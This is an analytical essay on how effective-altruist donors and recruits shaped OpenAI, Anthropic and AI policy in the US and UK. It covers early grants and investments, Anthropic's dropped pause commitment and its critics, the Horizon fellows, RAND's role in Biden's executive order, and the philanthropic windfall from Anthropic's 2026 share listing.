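OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant, so the grant can't have created it. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* recalls that Altman's attitude was closer to "hey would you like to join in on this?" than to a plea for money. Still, $30 million was a lot for OpenAI at the time. In 2024 the company said its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied as much as a third of the money that didn't come from Musk. OpenAI was looking for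 more funders in early 2018, when Musk left its board, and Microsoft didn't invest until 2019. Without the grant, OpenAI would probably have hired more slowly or turned to a large company sooner.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety-minded project. The defense that OpenAI hardly needed the grant therefore strengthens this criticism. The endorsement could have helped OpenAI recruit people who would never have built AGI for an ordinary technology company, though nobody has counted them.

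It is also hard to tell what Open Philanthropy got for its money. The same commenter said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him but lacked the staff and investor support to keep him out.

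### Early money for Anthropic

The critics have a better case with Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough.

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google (AI Business, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, 2021). Anthropic announced a further $580 million on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). Sam Bankman-Fried led that round, and the other investors included Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues.

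Gebru said that most of Anthropic's early money came from Bankman-Fried. The company's announcements don't give each investor's share, but for this to be true he would have had to invest more than $352 million of the $704 million total, or about three-fifths of the second round. That is quite plausible for the lead investor. Unlike the FTX Future Fund's grants, the money bought shares, and after FTX went bankrupt its estate sold them for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

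Schmidt's involvement suggests that Anthropic could have raised some money elsewhere. But in April 2022 it had about 40 employees and no product for sale, and ChatGPT was seven months away. Few conventional investors would have put $580 million into such a company. They became more important soon afterwards, and a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board in connection with its next funding round. Without Bankman-Fried and Tallinn, Anthropic would probably have started smaller and reached the frontier perhaps a year later, if at all.

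But delaying Anthropic wouldn't necessarily have delayed the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT without any of this money. Anthropic has said it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and chose not to release it then. Claude has since become a strong competitor to OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, so Anthropic's early investors probably contributed more to the race after 2023 than to its start.

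Large technology companies later invested far more than the early donors and investors.

| Company | Early money linked to effective altruism | Later investment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million grant in 2017 | Microsoft: $1 billion in 2019 and about $13 billion in all by 2023 |
| Anthropic | $704 million in 2021 and 2022, including some from unconnected investors | Amazon: up to $33 billion; Google: up to $2 billion in 2023 and more since; Microsoft and Nvidia: up to $15 billion |

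Augment's figure for Amazon includes money that depends on Anthropic reaching certain milestones. The figure for Microsoft and Nvidia is a planned amount from November 2025, reported in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so its first two rounds supplied about 0.5% of the total.

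That percentage understates the early investors' importance. Amazon could invest billions in Anthropic only because they had already paid to set it up. But the later sums suggest that the early investors soon lost any power to stop the company they had helped start. By 2024, Tallinn and Moskovitz could have sold all their shares without slowing it much.

### Recruits and their research

Effective altruists may have sped up AI more through their careers than through their money. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many were effective altruists. 80,000 Hours encouraged this with its career advice and job listings. Twenty extra recruits would have been half of Anthropic's staff in early 2022 but would hardly matter now that it has more than 5,000 employees.

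If a recruit had stayed away, the company would usually have hired the next-best applicant, so the recruit sped up AI only by the difference between them. That difference is small for most engineers but can be very large for someone who leads a breakthrough. When Anthropic announced its first funding round, it listed GPT-3 and "Scaling Laws" among its team's earlier research. Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors fall as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They gave investors reason to believe that spending more would reliably produce a better model.

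People who feared advanced AI therefore did some of the work that made it attractive to investors, and this probably sped up progress more than the OpenAI grant did. Others could have done the same work, since researchers at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had published similar curves in 2017. But OpenAI's team acted on the idea at a scale nobody else had tried, and another company might have taken a year or two longer.

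### Training on human feedback

Some people blame safety research itself, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developed partly to make AI safer, also made chatbots commercially useful. Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method in 2017. They wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily define.

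For a chatbot, the method starts by having the model write two answers to the same question and asking a person which is better. After many such comparisons, a second model learns to predict people's choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A scores one point higher and 95 percent if A scores three points higher. The developers then train the original model to write answers that get high scores. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written down what a good backflip was.

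A language model without such training continues whatever text it is given, so it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success led other companies to spend heavily on chatbots.

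Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay. He thought imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have fixed their products' most obvious faults some other way. He also saw human feedback as a necessary step towards harder alignment research. He was defending his own work, but he was probably right about the companies, since anyone selling a chatbot that rambled would have looked for a solution. The method may have brought useful chatbots forward by some months, which may have mattered more than usual because ChatGPT triggered so much investment.

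This criticism would apply to most practical alignment research. A model that does what its users want is easier to sell, so a safety researcher who wanted to avoid helping the industry at all would have to work on methods that companies don't need yet.

### The case for safety-minded developers

Anthropic's defenders argue that someone was going to build powerful AI, so it is better for cautious people to be among the leaders. Cautious developers, they say, can show competitors that safety measures are practical, study the strongest models and tell governments what to expect. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could also succeed commercially.

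Whether Anthropic's research and influence are worth speeding up AI depends on how large each effect is. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward by six months, and that each extra month of preparation would have cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Its research and influence would then have to cut that chance by more than 0.6 points to outweigh the lost time. If the race would have gone just as fast without Anthropic, even a small benefit would be enough.

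Some evidence suggests that good practices spread between AI companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company ran a wider range of tests and worked with outside testers. If companies were competing on safety, one would expect rivals to catch up with Anthropic in this way.

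The same index gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, so being worried about AI evidently doesn't guarantee running a careful company. Competitors can also copy one another's retreats. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said "Boy oh boy has that changed" in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

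### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy promised to stop training or deploying a model if its capabilities exceeded the company's safeguards. This promise was the strongest evidence that Anthropic would give up money for safety. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Atlas Daily described the new position as racing rivals instead of delaying risky AI.

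Anthropic argues that if it stopped building powerful AI and nobody else did, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its influence over them. In July 2026, Dario Amodei and more than 500 of his employees signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, along with hundreds of people at other AI companies. But as Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus, the company will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, and will carry out the statement's other proposals only if the whole industry does.

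A pause by every company would be better than a pause by one. But Anthropic already had less cautious competitors when it made its promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what they did. Donors and recruits who supported Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary now have to trust its leaders to make that decision under much greater commercial pressure.

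Mowshowitz says Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve its core plan, which he describes as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He also thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Anthropic's ownership structure was supposed to help it resist investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects most of the directors. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of shareholder votes on other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the trust weak and says that investors influence the company's governance. The *Form S-1* suggests that the founders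 have more control than the investors do, so the founders would be largely responsible if the company decided to continue when it ought to stop.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he complained that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. They also accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

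The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and its director, Hendrycks, signed it. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart. Tegmark, Nate Soares of MIRI and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds, also signed.

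People with very different views of AI joined them. They included Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement, which wants AI built as fast as possible, and Rumman Chowdhury, who comes from AI ethics. Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL thesis, also signed, taking the same side as several people the thesis describes.

Some of the organisers and signatories have competing interests. Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor, and Igor Babuschkin, another signatory, co-founded it. These ties don't make the charges false. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers pointed specifically to the dropped commitment to pause, which anyone can check. The word "quietly" is less fair, since the change made news at the time. The statement also doesn't identify a safer company at the frontier, so a reader could agree with every charge and still think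 Anthropic was more careful than xAI.

In Nolan's article, which appeared ten days after the statement, the spokesperson said that Anthropic remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre. The spokesperson defended the company in general terms but did not respond to each charge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. This is striking because people worried about safety founded Anthropic, but it is one person's report of his acquaintances' opinions.

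### Anthropic's account of its ties to effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have often described the company as if it had little to do with effective altruism. When WIRED asked Daniela Amodei about the movement in 2025, she said she wasn't the expert on it, didn't identify with the terminology and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement wasn't a theme of the organisation.

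Effective altruists quickly pointed out how much this omitted. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025. The couple's 2017 wedding page said they were both excited about effective altruism. Anthropic's trustees at the time included Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

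Some people in the movement thought it was unfair to use a wedding page against Amodei, and an Anthropic employee said that journalists look for the most damning quotations they can find. People are also free to stop identifying with a movement. But her answer would have given an ordinary reader a badly mistaken impression of the company's history. Anthropic asks the public to trust it on much more important matters, so it would have done better to describe these ties plainly.

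Torres (2026) makes the opposite mistake in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calling the company "basically an EA organization". Shultz (2026) is more careful in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writing that some of Anthropic's newly rich employees are openly effective altruists, some are "hiding in plain sight" and others are merely curious. Shultz also notes that Anthropic's largest private investors reportedly include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which didn't invest to promote effective altruism. Some of the company's harshest critics also come from the movement.

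## How much influence have these donors had on governments?

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, paid for staff in the US Congress and funded a think tank that helped with a presidential order. People from other organisations it funded advised the British government and took jobs in American agencies. Reporters have documented most of these payments and appointments. Their effect on policy is much harder to determine, because officials seldom say whose advice they took, and many of them wanted to act on AI anyway.

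### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical knowledge for policy jobs.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists where the fellows worked. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and each of his three main allies on the subject had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two of the congressional committees working on AI rules. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay fellows' salaries, but many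 of Politico's sources still saw a conflict of interest. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had run the programme independently even when Open Philanthropy was incubating it, and that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do short paid work tests. Those accepted get about ten weeks of part-time training, then talk to offices that might want them. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow for a year or two, and the fellow and the office decide what the fellow works on. One of the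 first fellows helped run the government's free COVID test programme.

These rules should stop a donor from telling a fellow what to put in a bill, but a donor can still influence Congress by paying for more people who know about AI to work there, some of whom will share the donor's worries. The influence can also outlast the grant, since everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. However, senators don't have to take fellows or listen to them.

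Zwetsloot also said that Open Philanthropy would become one of several funders. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that Horizon received $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 percent. Another $7.5 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust, which passes on donors' money to recipients they recommend. Coefficient has used the same trust to give to RAND. If Coefficient also recommended all of the trust's gifts to Horizon, its share would be 64 percent.

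The best evidence about policy concerns exports of advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists want to restrict. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, one fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researched them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

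National security hawks also wanted these controls, so Banks may not have needed persuading. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. Horizon is therefore unlikely to be running a disciplined lobby, though a donor could still get much of what it wanted from a group even if only half its members agreed with it.

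### RAND and Biden's executive order

RAND is a think tank that does most of its work for the federal government. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, which he had signed on 30 October. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The dispute was over the order's requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

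Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another gift of $10.5 million that October. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both as he chose, and he put the first towards a training programme in technology policy and a research fund meant to inform policymakers. The second gift came in the month Biden signed the order, so it can't have paid for much of the drafting.

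Senator Ted Cruz set out the case against RAND in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress the month before.

Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as an Anthropic trustee, although Matheny's term had been due to end more than eight months earlier.

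A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that researchers had provided technical analysis at policymakers' request. Shortly before the signing, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed a "key executive action". Both statements can be true if his staff did the work. Sella Nevo, who runs a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, complained to VentureBeat about Politico's "conspiratorial tone", since advising policymakers is what RAND does. He also pointed out that the order's provisions on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had appeared months earlier in companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

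RAND helped with the order, and Open Philanthropy's money probably gave it more staff for that work. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for any provision. The six matching recommendations could mean that RAND persuaded the White House, or that the White House went to RAND because they already agreed. RAND's *How We're Funded* gives its 2025 revenue as $469.7 million, about 70 percent of it from federal agencies. The 2023 gifts equal roughly 3 percent of that total, but they must have been a much larger share of RAND's budget for AI policy.

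The influence, whatever its size, didn't last. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology while working in the Biden White House. Matheny had founded the centre, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip export controls. The government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, and Buchanan says he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

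### The US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training AI models on human feedback. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source said officials had rushed him through the hiring process.

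The story relied on at least two anonymous people "with direct knowledge of the situation", and it didn't say whether they worked at NIST. An outside expert, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the testing Biden's order required, such as checking whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Kaushik also understood why measurement scientists might be nervous about evaluating hypothetical risks.

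Christiano got the job in April. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes the official defence that the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, had chosen people "who are the best in their fields". Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST staff who might be leaving and found none, and the department doesn't comment on staffing. Some people at NIST may well have objected, but there is no public evidence of a revolt.

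A complaint from Congress had better support. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST to object that it hadn't announced a competitive process for awarding the institute's research grants, one of which might go to RAND. An open competition would have been a sensible protection against favouritism, whatever anyone thought of effective altruism.

The institute was also easy to weaken. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) warned that planned layoffs could destroy it because most of its staff were still on probation. The Trump administration kept the institute but removed "safety" from its name.

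### Britain in 2023

British policy changed faster. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that put growth first and called it premature to regulate large language models. By November it had hosted the first international AI Safety Summit and founded the world's first AI safety institute. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the non-profit The Citizens for Byline Times, found effective altruism's "fingerprints and funding" all over the field that now had the government's attention.

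Its evidence was mostly about two people on the taskforce that became the institute. Christiano was on the advisory board, and David Krueger, who was helping to plan the research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The taskforce had also chosen Redwood Research, RAND and the Center for AI Safety as partners (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), and all three had received money from Open Philanthropy.

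But Christiano was one of seven initial board members, and three of the others were national security officials. Byline Times also found industry ties. Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, had co-founded a company whose investors included two founders of DeepMind. The department in charge didn't answer the reporters' questions. The taskforce's progress report had said that the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy would apply to all appointments, but didn't explain what that meant for someone like Krueger.

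AI companies probably had more to do with Sunak's change of mind. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) report in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met him in May 2023, discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. He announced one in June. All three writers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has received Open Philanthropy grants, so they aren't neutral about who deserves credit or blame. ChatGPT had also made AI hard for any prime minister to ignore.

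The donors had more influence on the taskforce's hiring. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. He had to hire quickly from a small field, and Open Philanthropy had spent years enlarging the part of it that studied catastrophic risk. Nevo similarly said that anyone with long experience in American AI security had probably dealt with effective altruists, because until recently they were among the few people working on it. This shortage of other experts is a good reply to claims of infiltration, but it also means that a donor who builds a field before governments need it can gain influence without lobbying.

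Work on present-day harms did become a lower priority in Whitehall. According to The Next Web (2023), the government dismissed its data-ethics advisory board that September, though a former official said there had never been the political will to use the centre's work. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), peers complained that ministers had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety. They also wanted more transparency at the new institute to guard against capture by vested interests. Clifford had told a House of Commons committee that he counted unacceptable bias as a safety risk.

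Donors who wanted regulation got a summit and a testing institute, but Sunak never turned his concern into binding rules. He said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and the next government promised a law that it still hadn't passed by July 2025.

In a smaller British case, Novara Media's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* (2023) reported that a new group, Labour for the Long Term, had given the future health secretary Wes Streeting £30,000 for a policy adviser. The group denied any alignment with longtermism or effective altruism.

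### Compared with the industry's lobbying

These sums are small by Washington standards. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro.

| Spending | Amount | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by five technology companies, 2022 | nearly $69 million | The companies |
| Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, 2023 | $16 million | RAND's president |
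| Horizon's first year as an independent non-profit | $2.66 million | The fellows and their host offices |

The companies spent about 26 times as much as Horizon. Much of their lobbying was about taxes, competition law and other subjects besides AI, so the gap on AI policy was smaller, perhaps much smaller. The money also buys different things. A lobbyist follows the client's instructions but needs an appointment to see a senator, while a Horizon fellow works for the senator every day and takes no instructions from the donor. A dozen well-placed fellows could have real influence in 2023, when few congressional staff knew much about AI, but they should matter less as offices hire experts.

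Other groups worked on AI policy with the same donor's help. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported in October 2023 that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for AI governance work. Another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said one of its founders was covering all its expenses.

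### The opposite charge

Gebru argued that effective altruist money helps AI companies. A second group of critics, mostly investors and Republicans, thinks it is being used against them. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) describes his case in the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology writer who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their funding to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and put the total at more than $1 billion.

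The donors are real and the total is plausible, but it includes years of spending on technical research, which isn't propaganda. Sacks's other evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. China and the United States differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of a few donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If the donors had swayed public opinion, people would probably share their fears, but existential risk came last among Americans' concerns about AI in a 2025 poll.

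Open Philanthropy replied that much of its work supports scientific progress, that AI has enormous potential, and that it funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. Adelstein said that the movement was more fragmented and less sinister than Sacks claimed, and rejected the label "cult" on the grounds that it saves 50,000 lives a year. Most effective altruists have never tried to influence an AI law, and much of their money goes to global health. This is a fair defence of the movement's members, but it doesn't show how much power its largest donors have.

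Gebru and Sacks can both be partly right, because AI companies have different interests. A licence that costs a large developer very little could keep a start-up out of the market. Chip export controls reduce Nvidia's sales but protect American developers from Chinese competition. Cruz made both charges when he wrote that Biden's order would discourage innovation and protect established companies. Donors can also help different sides at different times. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017 and later funded people who wanted stricter rules for it.

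The charges do conflict over particular laws. If safety groups mainly served the large companies, those companies should support the groups' bills. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the California bill on catastrophic harm from AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. The companies' opposition counts against Gebru's version in this case, except perhaps for Anthropic. The veto also suggests that the donors' network is much weaker than Sacks thinks.

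Both critics also assume that the warnings are exaggerated. If they aren't, donors who got governments to test dangerous models did something useful, and some companies may also have profited from it.

### The campaigns of 2026

The administration's hostility continued into 2026. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

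Yet some of Trump's own supporters wanted measures similar to those sought by the people Sacks had attacked. Media Matters describes an open letter in which more than 60 of the president's allies, including Steve Bannon, urged the government to test and approve AI models. Trump then signed his own order that year, after Sacks had left his post. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* welcomed it for letting national security agencies test the most powerful models, with the companies' consent. The administration had become worried about models that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Officials who despised effective altruism had come to support testing because of what the models could do, which makes it harder to believe that only donors' money had persuaded Biden and Sunak.

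Both sides also spent heavily on the midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million, the largest publicly known gift on the pro-safety side, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded the network to which Public First Action belongs. Because Anthropic is an AI company, Gebru would find its gift suspicious, and Sacks would find it hard to describe the gift as part of a plot against the industry.

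After the November vote, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, although AI seemed to have decided few races.

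## Should private donors steer this field when their wealth comes from AI companies?

Nobody elected the donors who fund AI safety work, and some people would object to their influence wherever the money came from. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, debated this in July 2026 before an audience that included founders and AI company employees. Asterisk magazine published an edited transcript, *What should we do about all this AI money?* Coefficient funds Asterisk, which hosted the debate, though Asterisk says it keeps full editorial control. Reich has a connection too, since he was on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy split off from it.

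### Power or personal giving?

Reich described large-scale philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". On this view, it is a form of power that people in a democracy should scrutinise, not just be grateful for. His example was Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising, liked it, and decided to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but doesn't have Gates's money to act on them.

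He doesn't want to abolish large foundations. They can pay for experiments that take longer than an election cycle, collect evidence on what worked, and then ask a legislature to adopt the successes. The public's approval at that stage would make the donor's power legitimate. He thinks donors are in most danger of becoming plutocrats when they try to change public policy.

Berger came to philanthropy after meeting the philosopher Peter Singer in college and asking what he personally owed to other people. He went to work at GiveWell, advising donors who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He sees a billionaire's giving as much the same activity on a larger scale, and thinks that making donors justify it to the public would leave too little room for individual freedom. He also pointed out that elections and markets neglect some of the people who most need help. Children who would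 benefit from a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections, and their families can't pay enough to interest drug companies.

Reich replied that moral convictions don't entitle anyone to a public subsidy for acting on them. By Berger's own account, the tax subsidy for an American donor in the top bracket can approach two to one, while people who don't itemise their deductions get nothing. Reich conceded more on global poverty, because there is no world government whose approval a donor could seek. He called humanitarian giving a worthy second best to politics.

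Reich is right that scale matters, since giving a research group $100 million might decide what a field studies in a way that giving it $100 doesn't. Berger's point about neglected people is strong for malaria but weaker for AI safety, because an AI catastrophe would also kill voters in rich countries, who can ask their governments to prevent it. Future generations can't, but appealing to their interests reopens the disputes about longtermism.

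Berger made a better case for AI safety in his interview with Smith. He said philanthropy could build technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it had trained. Reich could accept this as an experiment awaiting public approval. He would probably be warier of donors who pay for staff in Congress.

Reich also had advice for people newly rich from AI. He said wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend the money in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these. He suggested they could manage all three by giving to an organisation such as Coefficient, which already has about 180 employees. That would also give more decisions to the field's largest funder.

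### What the listings change

Until now, most philanthropic money for AI safety has come from Facebook shares. Much of the next wave is likely to come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and began trading the next day, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI was planning a listing too. On 19 October, before either company had listed, Olson (2026) predicted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the two listings would create the world's largest charitable organisations.

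Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. In October, the pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Four weeks later, it was worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The founders can change their minds, because the pledges are, in the words of Anthropic's prospectus, "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

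About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that a long-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, to which the company would add another $53 billion.

Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says this structure will let the fund switch between different forms of giving. As of October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

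The table below applies different share prices to the holdings and estimates that Canelakes and Pollard report.

| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Employees' pledges and company match | Founders' pledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 (half the offer price) | $35 billion | $33 billion | $56 billion | $124 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $70 billion | $66 billion | $112 billion | $248 billion |
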